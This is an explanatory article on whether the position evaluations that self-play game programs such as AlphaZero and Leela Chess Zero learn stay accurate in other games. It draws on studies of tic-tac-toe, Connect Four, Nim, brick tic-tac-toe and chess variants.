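# How far evaluations learned by self-play carry over to other games

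## What a self-play evaluation measures

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against itself or its earlier versions. Programs trained this way learn to estimate who will win from a position and to propose moves. The best known is DeepMind's AlphaZero, and researchers have built others for Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Hex and many other games. How well these programs play is a separate question from whether their estimates stay reliable when the position, opponent, board or rules differ from those in training. That reliability depends first on what the estimates measure.

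Evaluation functions are much older than self-play. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2020) traces the usual design of game-playing programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each position it reaches is. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design with an evaluation that people wrote and tuned by hand. AlphaZero keeps both parts but learns the evaluation from games against itself, starting with only the rules.

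### The training loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. For a position s, it returns p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a number between −1 and 1. The part that produces p is called the policy network and the part that produces v is called the value network, although they share most of their weights. The weights θ start out random, so both outputs are noise at first.

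The program then plays games against itself, and before every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search. This search builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations, 800 per move during AlphaZero's training. For each move a from each position s in the tree, the program keeps a visit count N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the simulations that passed through the move, and the probability P(s,a) that the policy network gave it. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write out the rule for choosing where a simulation goes next. It takes the move with the largest

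Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum runs over all moves b from s, and c sets how much the search explores. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the value network evaluates it. The program passes that value back up the path and updates N and Q for each move on the way. If the simulation reaches a finished game, the rules supply the score and the network plays no part.

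As an invented example, suppose a position has had 16 simulations and c is 2. Move A has prior probability 0.6, nine visits and an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 × 4/10 = 0.58. Move B has prior probability 0.1, one visit and an average value of 0.3, so its score is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.70. If the other moves score lower, B gets the next simulation because of its high first evaluation. If that simulation returns −0.5, B's average drops to −0.1 and its score to about 0.17, and the search returns to A.

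After the last simulation the program turns the visit counts at the root into probabilities π, in the simplest case each move's share of the visits, and draws its move from them. It also mixes random noise into the policy network's probabilities at the root, so that the games vary. At the end of the game the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Each position from the game now has two training targets, the search probabilities π for the policy network and the final result z for the value network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

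l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term pulls v towards the result. The middle term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term penalises large weights (its c is a different constant from the one in the search rule). The updated network then plays the next games. Its better predictions improve the search, which in turn supplies better targets. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions, drawn from 44 million games.

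### From a value to an expected score

A network minimises squared error by predicting the average of its targets. If the side to move won seven of ten games from some position, drew two and lost one, the average of z is (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6, so training pushes v towards 0.6. In general, v ≈ E[z | s], the expected result given the position s.

Chess players count a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A value v converts to this scale as (1 + v)/2, so v = 0.6 becomes an expected score of 0.8. This matches the ten games, in which seven wins and two draws make 8 points out of 10. The formula works because v is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, so adding 1 and halving gives the probability of a win plus half that of a draw. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) uses this expected score to compare versions of chess.

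In a game without draws, an expected score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of winning. In chess, it could instead mean a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of drawing. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, estimated the probability of winning, since its games always had a winner.

### A forecast about particular players

In the training data, z is the result of a game between two copies of the program, each using 800 simulations per move and some deliberate noise. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, describes in its abstract a network trained to predict the program's own moves and the winner of its own games. The value v therefore predicts the result of a game between those players. In game theory, a position's value is the result under perfect play by both sides, which depends only on the position and the rules. Self-play may move v towards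 the game-theoretic value as the players improve, but the loss does not include that value.

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and nine variants, and recorded White's average score from the starting position under three conditions. In ordinary chess, White scored 54.1% in the self-play games at the end of training, 51.8% when the program had one second per move, and 50.8% when it had one minute. The position and rules were the same each time, but the score moved towards the 50% that most experts expect from perfect play. The researchers also varied how they randomised the openings, so thinking time was not the only difference between the conditions, and a one-point gap is small given that the one-minute figure comes from 1,000 games. But the score fell at both steps in all ten versions of chess, which is unlikely to be chance.

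A self-play evaluation can be far off when the opponent changes. Averaged over both colours, a program playing itself must score 50%. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the AlphaZero work, reports that AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games in the final shogi match against Elmo, a champion shogi program. A value network that perfectly predicted AlphaZero's self-play results would have underestimated AlphaZero's score by at least 41 percentage points, on average, at the start of those games.

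The designers of a self-play system also choose who the players are. *Polygames*, by Cazenave, Chen and colleagues, describes an open-source system of the same name that pits its newest network against older ones from an archive to keep training stable. Its values are therefore forecasts of results against a mixed population of opponents.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures more directly, outside board games, how forecasts get worse as behaviour changes. It studies MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment instead of being given the rules. The researchers trained agents on three single-player tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout), listed every short sequence of actions from sampled states, and compared the rewards the learned model predicted with the real ones. The errors were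 larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The researchers also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's behaviour at other stages. Each model did best on behaviour from its own stage, though the effect was weak in Breakout. For two-player games the result is an analogy, because these tasks have no opponent and the errors are in the learned model rather than a value network. The analogy is close, though, because a predictor fitted to one way of playing got worse as the play moved away from it.

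### General algorithm, general network

AlphaZero's reputation for generality concerns its learning procedure. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each of their three games, starting from random weights. The instances shared the algorithm, the network architecture and nearly all the settings; the 2018 version of the paper lists the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule as the exceptions. The trained chess weights could not have run on a shogi position, because the chess network takes in 119 planes of 8 × 8 numbers and outputs probabilities for 4,672 possible moves, while the shogi network takes in 362 planes of 9 × 9 and outputs probabilities for 11,259. Tomašev and colleagues also trained a network from scratch for each chess variant, for a million steps each. So AlphaZero's success in many games is not evidence that what a network learned in one of them holds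 in another.

A general network uses the same weights in the source game, where they were trained, and in a target game. Using them with no further training in the target game is zero-shot transfer, and continuing to train them there is fine-tuning. Cazenave and colleagues tested transfer between board sizes in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. They trained a network on a 13 × 13 board and then used it on a 19 × 19 one. An ordinary network fails at this because some of its layers have one weight for every point of the board. Theirs applied the same small filters all over the board and summarised each resulting map by its maximum and average, so the number of weights did not depend on board size. They report that the program, playing with search, was strong at once on the larger board, but needed some fine-tuning before it beat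 top human players. They do not report how good the network's values were.

### Three sources of error

When someone reads a trained network's value in a new setting, it can be wrong for three reasons.

- The network may approximate badly. Training fits v to the positions that came up in self-play, and on positions unlike those its output is an extrapolation.
- The players may differ from those in training, so that a correct forecast about the old players is a wrong one about the new.
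- The rules may change what the position is worth. In ordinary chess a knight is worth about three pawns; in a variant where pawns can also step sideways, Tomašev and colleagues estimate it at 1.8.

These add up in a simple inequality. Take one position and four expected scores for it:

- A, the network's estimate;
- B, the true expected score in the source game between the training players;
- C, the true expected score in the source game between the new players;
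- D, the true expected score in the target game between the new players.

The error that matters is the distance from A to D, and by the triangle inequality

|A − D| ≤ |A − B| + |B − C| + |C − D|

with one term for each source of error: approximation, players, rules.

Suppose a network trained on ordinary chess gives White v = 0.12 in the starting position, an expected score of 56%. That number is invented; the others come from Tomašev and colleagues. B is White's score of 54.1% in the training games, and C is White's score of 50.8% at a minute per move. D could come from either of two variants. In Torpedo chess, pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and White scores 54.0% at a minute per move. In Pawn-back chess, pawns may step back one square, and White scores 50.1%.

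| | Ordinary chess to Torpedo | Ordinary chess to Pawn-back |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation, A to B | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Players, B to C | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rules, C to D | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Sum, the upper bound | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Actual error, A to D | 2.0 points | 5.9 points |

Torpedo changes the rules more than Pawn-back does, but its total error is smaller because two of its errors happen to nearly cancel. Its rules add almost exactly as much to White's advantage as the longer thinking time had taken away. In Pawn-back, all three errors have the same sign, so the total error equals the bound. A small total error in one target game is therefore weak evidence that any of the three errors is small, and the errors may not cancel in another game.

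The inequality applies only when the position makes sense in both games, because otherwise B and C do not exist. The starting position of chess can be used for pawn variants, but a Go position cannot be used for chess. Even closely related games can overlap only partially. When Tomašev and colleagues compared four openings across their chess variants, they had to leave out the variant in which pawns move only one square at a time, because the openings begin with moves that are illegal there. If two games share no positions, an experimenter can still measure the total error in the target game but cannot divide it up in this way.

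The "players" must also exist in both games. In the example, the new player is a procedure in which AlphaZero is trained afresh for the rules in question and given a minute per move. The split between players and rules also depends on which is changed first. If the rules are changed to Torpedo first, White's score rises from 54.1% to 57.0% in training games, then falls to 54.0% with the longer thinking time. In this order, the rules account for 2.9 points and the players for 3.0. The order makes only a slight difference here, but the difference could be larger in other cases.

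### Playing strength and evaluation accuracy

Most experiments on transfer report a win rate, which measures how the whole agent (value network, policy network and search together) performs against the opponents the experimenters picked. The value network's accuracy is a separate measure of how close its estimates are to the true values or, less demandingly, whether it ranks better positions above worse ones. Calibration is a third measure, of whether positions with a stated expected score of 80% actually yield 80% of the points.

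A network can rank positions well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every value it gives ruins its calibration but leaves its ranking unchanged. A program that moves to the best-rated next position would play the same games as before, though a tree search might not, because the halved values would count for less against the exploration term in its selection rule. Conversely, a network that rates every position in a balanced collection at 50% is perfectly calibrated on that collection but useless for choosing a move. Grupen and colleagues tested play and values separately on small solved games, and found that AlphaZero played optimally while many of its values were badly wrong.

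Search is the main reason such a combination is possible. Near the end of a game, the simulations reach finished positions, where the true result replaces the network's guess. Further from the end, the search averages over many evaluations. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel in a large subtree, whereas the older alpha-beta search of chess programs, which backs up the single best line, carries the biggest errors to the root. The argument works for independent errors. If each evaluation is off by a random 0.4 or so, the average of a hundred is off by about 0.04. But if the network overrates a whole type of position by 0.3, the average of a hundred such positions is still 0.3 too high. Errors in an unfamiliar game seem likely to be shared in this way, because positions in one subtree look alike, so averaging should help least in new games, where it is most needed.

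The policy network also compensates for errors in the value network. Grupen and colleagues point out that nothing in the training loss forces the two outputs to agree, and they show positions in which the policy network picks the winning move while the value network predicts a loss. The agent still plays well because a good policy network sends most simulations down sensible lines. In MuZero, He and colleagues found a related effect. When they removed the policy network's guidance and let the search explore freely, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks. The search did much better with the guidance, apparently because it stayed among the actions for which the model was accurate.

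The policy network may also guide the search badly in a target game, since it comes from the same source game as the value network. A transferred agent that plays badly could have a poor policy network, a poor value network or too little search, and an experimenter cannot tell which from its win rate. To learn about the evaluations, the experimenter has to take v directly from the network, without search, and compare it with results obtained some other way.

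## Known answers in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim

In a solved game, researchers can compare a network's values with exact results. A computer finds these results by working backwards from finished games. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position, and drawn otherwise.

### Perfect play with wrong values

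Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on three such games: tic-tac-toe, the same game on a 4 × 4 board, and Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. With perfect play, both forms of tic-tac-toe end in a draw, and the first player wins Connect Four. After 500,000 training games of ordinary tic-tac-toe, the researchers had the agent play 1,000 games against a perfect opponent, some as first player and some as second. They also calculated the squared difference between the network's value and the true value for every legal position.

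The agent quickly learned to draw, which is the best possible result against such an opponent. Its values were much less accurate than its play. They lie between −1 and 1, so the squared error cannot exceed 4, and it exceeds 1 only if the position is really won or lost and the value has the wrong sign. A noticeable group of positions had errors above 1. Another had errors above 3.5, which means the network gave a won position an expected score below 7%, or a lost one a score above 93%. About 4% of all positions had errors above 3.

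The errors were largest in positions that had come up rarely or never in training. Once an agent plays well, it stops reaching the positions that follow from bad moves, so the value network gets few training targets for them. Games against a perfect opponent seldom reach those positions either, so the match results did not reveal the errors.

A control run shows that the network could have learned the right values. The researchers trained another agent that started its games from random legal positions instead of the empty board, and it made no errors above 3. Its training targets still came from self-play, so the first agent erred because it lacked experience of the positions. The control also makes it unlikely that the errors reflect a gap between self-play results and perfect play. Random starts do not solve the problem in large games, though, because a program can visit only a tiny fraction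 of their positions.

The policy network had gaps too. In his dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) repeated the matches without search, so the agent drew its moves straight from the policy network. Its results were considerably worse.

### Measuring disagreement between policy and value

Grupen and colleagues call contradictions between the two networks policy-value misalignment. To measure it, they turn the value network into a second policy. For each legal move a, the program takes the value v(a) of the position that the move leads to, counted from the side of the player making it. The second policy then gives the move the probability

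π_v(a) = exp v(a) / Σ exp v(b)

where the sum runs over all legal moves b. The misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the search probabilities π and this second policy:

D = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_v(a) )

As an invented example, suppose the search gives move A a probability of 90% and moves B and C 5% each. If the value network rates the resulting positions at −0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the second policy gives A only 16%, and D is about 1.37. If the values are instead 0.9, −0.9 and −0.9, the second policy gives A 75%, and D falls to about 0.07.

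The measure is flawed because it can show misalignment even when the values are perfect. Values lie between −1 and 1, so the second policy can never make one move more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as another. If a position has one winning move and eight losing ones, and the search puts all its probability on the winning move, perfect values still give D = 0.73. This may partly explain why the agent trained from random positions had very accurate values but a higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero.

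The researchers then made two changes to training:

- Value-informed selection makes the agent choose some of its self-play moves, at random, from the second policy instead of from the search. The games therefore also test the moves that the value network favours.
- Value-informed symmetric augmentation makes rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies of each training position. The program adds to the training data the copy whose value differs most from that of the original, and reverses the result if the colours have changed.

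In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the combined method cut misalignment by about half and reduced the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%. The average generalisation error, or the error on positions that training had neglected, fell from 1.44 to 0.64.

The larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers searched for bad evaluations. They had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search gave the lowest probability, and kept the endgame positions with a squared error above 1. They found 10,241 of these in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

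| | AlphaZero | With both changes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, misalignment | 1.41 | 0.327 | 76% |
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe, value error | 2.63 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Connect Four, misalignment | 0.975 | 0.425 | 56.5% |
| Connect Four, value error | 2.36 | 1.29 | 45% |

The largest reductions thus come from positions picked because AlphaZero had evaluated them wrongly, where almost any other network would look better. Three separately trained AlphaZero networks made large errors in the 4 × 4 positions, so the errors were not specific to one training run. But the improved values are still poor. Every position in these two sets is won or lost, so a network that always output 0 would have an average error of exactly 1, which is lower than 1.20 or 1.29.

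### Moving one brick

An agent that starts from the usual position can often avoid positions it has never seen, but a small change to the starting position can make that impossible. Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, tested this with a game in which players try to get four in a row on a 7 × 7 board, where one square holds a brick and neither player can use it. A full board counts as a win for the second player, so there are no draws, and Tan and Motani argue that the first player can force a win wherever the brick is.

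Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick on the centre square, D4, and then moved the brick one square diagonally, to E5. The opponent was a minimax program that looked two moves ahead and scored the resulting lines with a table written by hand. The program won every game in which it moved first, so they used it as a stand-in for perfect play.

With the brick on D4, AlphaZero moved first and won 100–0. With the brick on E5, it lost 0–100. The scores were the same whether it used its policy network alone, 100 simulations per move or 1,000. A plain Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random moves to the end of the game instead of using a network, scored 51–49 in both settings. On the changed board, the trained agent did worse than this untrained search, though the comparison is uneven because the search used 10,000 simulations.

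Such lopsided scores suggest that the players repeated nearly the same game, so the hundred losses may result from the same one or two mistakes. Tan and Motani also trained agents with the brick placed at random on two or three different squares. In a more informative test, each agent played ten games as first player for each of the 49 possible brick positions.

| Brick squares in training | Wins out of 490, 100 simulations | Wins out of 490, 1,000 simulations |
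|---|---|---|
| D4 | 139 (28.4%) | 364 (74.3%) |
| D3, D4 | 306 (62.4%) | 415 (84.7%) |
| C3, D3, D4 | 443 (90.4%) | 483 (98.6%) |

The network receives the brick's location as a separate layer of its input. If the brick is always on D4 during training, that layer never changes, so the network cannot learn how a brick elsewhere would affect the game. Training with the brick on a second square as well made the network play much better. Ten times as much search also helped on average, but won no games with the brick on E5.

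Both agents with varied training won 100–0 at E5, but this is a clean test only for the agent trained on D3 and D4, which had not met a brick there in training. The agent trained on three squares probably had, because Tan and Motani added mirrored copies of positions to the training data and E5 is a mirror image of C3.

These scores all measure whole agents. The policy network alone lost every game at E5, and a search that used the value network did not fix this, so both outputs are suspect. However, Tan and Motani did not measure how far off the values were.

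### Nim and parity

Gaps in experience would matter less if the network learned a rule that holds in every position, and Nim has a short rule of this kind. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The game is impartial, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position.

Suppose the heaps contain 3, 4 and 5 counters. Written in binary, they are:

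| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The player to move is losing exactly when every column has an even number of 1s, that is, when the nim-sum is zero. Here the twos column has an odd number, so the player to move can win by taking two counters from the heap of 3. This leaves 1, 4 and 5, with every column even. Any reply changes one heap and so makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make them all even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the opponent eventually faces it and has no move left.

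A number's parity, whether it is even or odd, depends on every item counted. If the heap of 3 is hidden and only the heaps of 4 and 5 are visible, exactly one of the eight sizes the hidden heap could have, from 0 to 7, makes the position lost for the player to move. The same holds for any other two heaps smaller than 8, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) points out that in chess or Go, part of the board usually gives some indication. A network learns by strengthening features that correlate with the result, and in Nim no feature of only part of the position does.

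Mistakes in self-play add to the difficulty, because the player who wins a training game may not be the one who should have won from a given position. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, models this noise simply: if each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of swapping the winner, the final result is right only 68% of the time. The figure is only an illustration because, as Riis notes, a real mistake in Nim need not swap the winner.

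Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then with a sixth heap of 11 and a seventh of 13. They counted the value an agent gave a position as correct if its sign matched the true winner. Accuracy reached 90% with five heaps, a little over 60% with six and about 50% with seven. The policy network chose moves much better than random with five heaps, but hardly better than random with seven.

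The 90% score in the five-heap game is no better than a network would get by calling every position a win for the player to move, since only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero. Lost positions are rarer in the larger games, at 7.5% and 6.4%. If Zhou and Riis sampled those positions evenly, the networks' scores of 60% and 50% are far below what the same constant answer would achieve. The value figures therefore do not show that any of the networks could tell won positions from lost ones. The policy network's decline is better evidence that learning failed as heaps were added.

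Individual positions show the failure more clearly. From the five-heap start, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the heap of 9. If the opponent first takes two counters from the heap of 7, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning move is to take seven from the 9. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rated the result of taking eight as terrible, at −0.99, but the search still did not find the winning move, whose reported share of the visits works out at about nine out of 4.2 million.

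With seven heaps, the starting position itself was beyond the agent. The policy network spread its probability almost evenly and the values were all close to zero. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the three winning moves had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. (The third winning move that Zhou and Riis list fails the nim-sum check. The correct one takes three counters from the heap of 9, and they give no figure for it.)

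Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can be far from an expert. Suppose a game of Nim starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. A player who first removes the heap of 2 wins whatever happens next, because the players must take the remaining hundred counters one at a time. An agent can become a champion by memorising that move, but an expert would need to know the parity of a hundred heaps. An agent used in a changed game generally needs to be closer to an expert.

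Two control experiments with five heaps support parity as the cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with lookup tables that store each position separately. The policy table reached 80% accuracy, about twice the network's, though the value table did no better than the value network. In the second, they gave each player their own heaps, so that the winning plan was to take one counter at a time and parity no longer mattered. The network learned that plan within ten rounds of training. This version is also much easier in every other way, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of parity. They also did not try many settings or network designs, and the network they chose reads the heaps in order, although order is irrelevant in Nim.

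Riis examines whether a network could represent the rule at all. A classical theorem establishes that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity for inputs of every length if the number of layers stays fixed and the circuit's size grows only polynomially. Riis proves that restricted networks, whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed range however large the board is, are no more powerful than such circuits, so no family of these networks can play perfect Nim on boards of every size. The proof does not cover ordinary networks, and it concerns what a network can express, not what training finds.

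The network can avoid the obstacle if it also sees the previous position and that position had a nim-sum of zero, because it then only has to cancel the opponent's last change. For example, if the opponent cuts the 5 to 2 from heaps of 1, 4 and 5, the fours, twos and ones columns all change, and cutting the 4 to 3 changes them back. Riis trained ordinary networks on a million examples with 20 heaps, supplying the correct moves. The network that saw both positions learned to return the nim-sum to zero, while the one that saw only the current position had low accuracy. The method does not help with an arbitrary position, and Riis did not test whether self-play would discover it.

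### From small games to large ones

Tic-tac-toe shows that a program can get perfect results with inaccurate values, so perfect results alone do not guarantee accurate values in a game of any size. The cause, gaps in training, also seems likely to affect larger games. Half a million training games left gaps in a game with only a few thousand positions, and training in chess or Go covers a far smaller share of the possible positions. Zhou and Riis found a related error in full-size chess, in a position they built to mimic a small Nim game. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search needed only three positions to find it.

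It is harder to infer how often such errors occur in large games. A tic-tac-toe network can do well by memorising the few positions that good players reach, without having to generalise. A Go network meets new positions in nearly every game, so it has to learn patterns that carry over. Its errors on unfamiliar positions could therefore be rarer, even though it has seen a smaller share of them. Parity is also an extreme case, chosen because knowing only part of the input doesn't help to determine it.

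The networks and searches were also small. The tic-tac-toe network had two residual blocks (groups of layers) and used 25 simulations per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. An average over all legal positions also gives absurd positions the same weight as those that players reach. A fairer comparison needs exact answers in a game too large to memorise. Chess endgame tablebases provide them by listing the result of every position with only a few pieces left.

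## Unusual positions and variant rules in chess

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) notes that chess engines find strong moves in almost any position but, unlike endgame tablebases, can seldom guarantee that a move is best. Zhou and Riis note that Leela Chess Zero can look up results in tablebases. A researcher who wanted to check its value network against tablebases would therefore have to switch that feature off.

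When a position has too many pieces for a tablebase, its exact value is known only if someone has found a forced result. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a test of Leela on one such position, a composed puzzle with a forced mate. Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Its policy network gave the key first move a probability of 7.4% and a capture 15.8%, and the search then spent 92.5% of its effort on the capture. This is a single puzzle, and composers try to make their solutions hard to find, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are.

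### Positions that should have equal values

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found errors without needing to know any position's true value. They compared Leela's evaluations of pairs of positions that must be worth the same. If the true value of both is t, and Leela gives them a and b, then

|a − b| ≤ |a − t| + |b − t|

so at least one evaluation is wrong by half the gap or more. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a gap of 0.5 means that one of the two expected scores is off by at least 12.5 percentage points.

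The researchers used four checks:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, making it does not change the value.
- Recommended moves: making the move that Leela rates best should hardly change the value.
- Mirroring: exchanging the roles of White and Black gives an equivalent position.
- Board transformations: if there are no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.

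The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. The last used 200,000 randomly generated positions without pawns, in which both players had the same four pieces. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation.

| Check | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
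| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large gaps were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force mate.

Leela did worst on the rotated and reflected boards, which are also the least like normal games. But the higher rate is partly due to the method, because the researchers tried seven transformations of each board and recorded the largest gap, while they made only one comparison in each of the other checks. The low rate for mirroring probably comes from how programs like AlphaZero encode a position. They present the board from the side of the player to move, so a position and its mirror image give the network almost the same input.

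Most of this consistency came from search. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different numbers of positions searched. With one position, which means using the raw network, the gap was above 0.5 in 3.2% of cases. The rate fell to 0.07% with 100 positions and 0.03% with 400. Searching 3,200 positions instead of 400 brought a smaller improvement, making gaps of various sizes between 3 and 6.6 times rarer.

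The 3.2% probably overstates the value network's errors. Without search, the recommended move comes from the policy network. If that move is a blunder, the value should fall after it, so both evaluations may be correct. Small gaps between the two evaluations may also be harmless, because the value network predicts the results of games between players who sometimes err, and a player who has just made the best move has one fewer chance to do so. Neither explanation applies to forced moves, but Fluri and colleagues do not report a figure for forced moves without search.

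The researchers found more bad evaluations when they searched for positions that Leela evaluated differently after a half-turn of the board. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the boards with the largest gaps between the two evaluations. Leela searched 1,600 positions per evaluation. In three runs, between 0.2% and 0.5% of the boards had gaps above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of randomly generated boards. A low error rate on typical positions therefore does not rule out a higher one on some kinds of position, and a change of rules or starting position could lead players into them.

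Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that uses a form of alpha-beta search. One version evaluates positions with a small neural network and the other with a function that people wrote by hand. The researchers gave each version enough search to match Leela's playing strength, which took about 81,000 positions for the network and 4.1 million for the handwritten function. On rotated and reflected boards, the network version had gaps above 0.5 in 1.8% of cases and the handwritten version in 0.4%. Equal strength thus went with unequal consistency. When the researchers cut the handwritten version to 81,000 positions as well, its rate rose to 6.9%, so its advantage had come from the extra search. (The Stockfish and Leela rates are not comparable, because Stockfish gives the extreme values of −1 and 1 to positions that are only very likely to be lost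 or won.)

A program can pass all four checks and still be wrong. For example, a network that rated every position at 0 would be perfectly consistent. The failure rates are therefore lower bounds on the error rates.

### Hiding positions from a network

The master games in these checks probably resemble much of Leela's training data. To be sure that a position is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, experimenters need to control that data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, using a transformer with about 270 million parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

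The researchers started with ChessBench, a collection of 528 million positions from games on Lichess, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated best. They removed about 2.5 million positions in which a player had either more pieces of some type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Either situation can arise only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and become another piece.

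The network reads a position as a line of text and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves. Mészáros and colleagues always took the most probable move, without searching or blocking illegal moves. The results bear only indirectly on self-play evaluations because the network learned by imitating Stockfish on positions from people's games, and because it outputs move probabilities, not values. Its closest counterpart in AlphaZero is therefore the policy network.

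The researchers compared its moves with the choices of a newer version of Stockfish on several sets of about 1,000 positions:

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
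| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Knights-and-rooks boards | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into the same arrangement for both players. The researchers constructed the knights-and-rooks boards as an extreme case, where White has three to fifteen knights and two to four rooks, and Black has only a king.

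### Obeying the rules and choosing well

The two sets of puzzles give the cleanest comparison, because almost every puzzle position has only one good move. Agreement with Stockfish fell by less than three percentage points on the puzzles of the removed kinds, and the share of puzzles the network solved from beginning to end fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. It made only four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles, all involving a pinned piece, one that cannot move without exposing its own king to capture. Since 342 boards had a pinned piece, the network usually handled pins correctly. It had learned most of the rules in a form that did not depend on the number of queens or the colour of the bishops' squares.

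The lower agreement on the other game positions is harder to interpret. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, and the network gets no credit for choosing one that differs from Stockfish's choice. These positions also come mostly from late in the game, while the ordinary ones come from all stages, so the fall from 56% to about 30% combines the effects of unfamiliar pieces and game stage.

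The same problem affects the knights-and-rooks boards, where White should usually be winning easily. But the network's choices there were close to random. If a board has 70 legal moves, a plausible number with so many knights and rooks, a random legal move would be Stockfish's first choice 1.4% of the time and in its top ten 14% of the time. The network's figures were 2.0% and 13.8%. Its moves were still legal nine times in ten, so it could apply the rules on these boards, but it showed almost no sign of choosing good moves.

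Legal moves are easy to find in a Chess960 starting position, because the pawns are on their usual squares and every normal pawn advance is legal. Mészáros and colleagues list the network's first moves in the 959 unfamiliar starting positions. It advanced the queen's pawn two squares in 360 of them and the c-pawn two squares in 335. These two moves made up 72% of its choices but only 28% of Stockfish's, which adapted more to the arrangement of the pieces. The network made 851 pawn advances and 74 legal knight moves, and its moves in the other 34 positions were illegal. When it tried something other than a pawn advance, its move was therefore illegal about a third of the time (34 out of 108). Its 96.5% rate of legal moves mostly reflects pawn advances that are legal however the other pieces are arranged.

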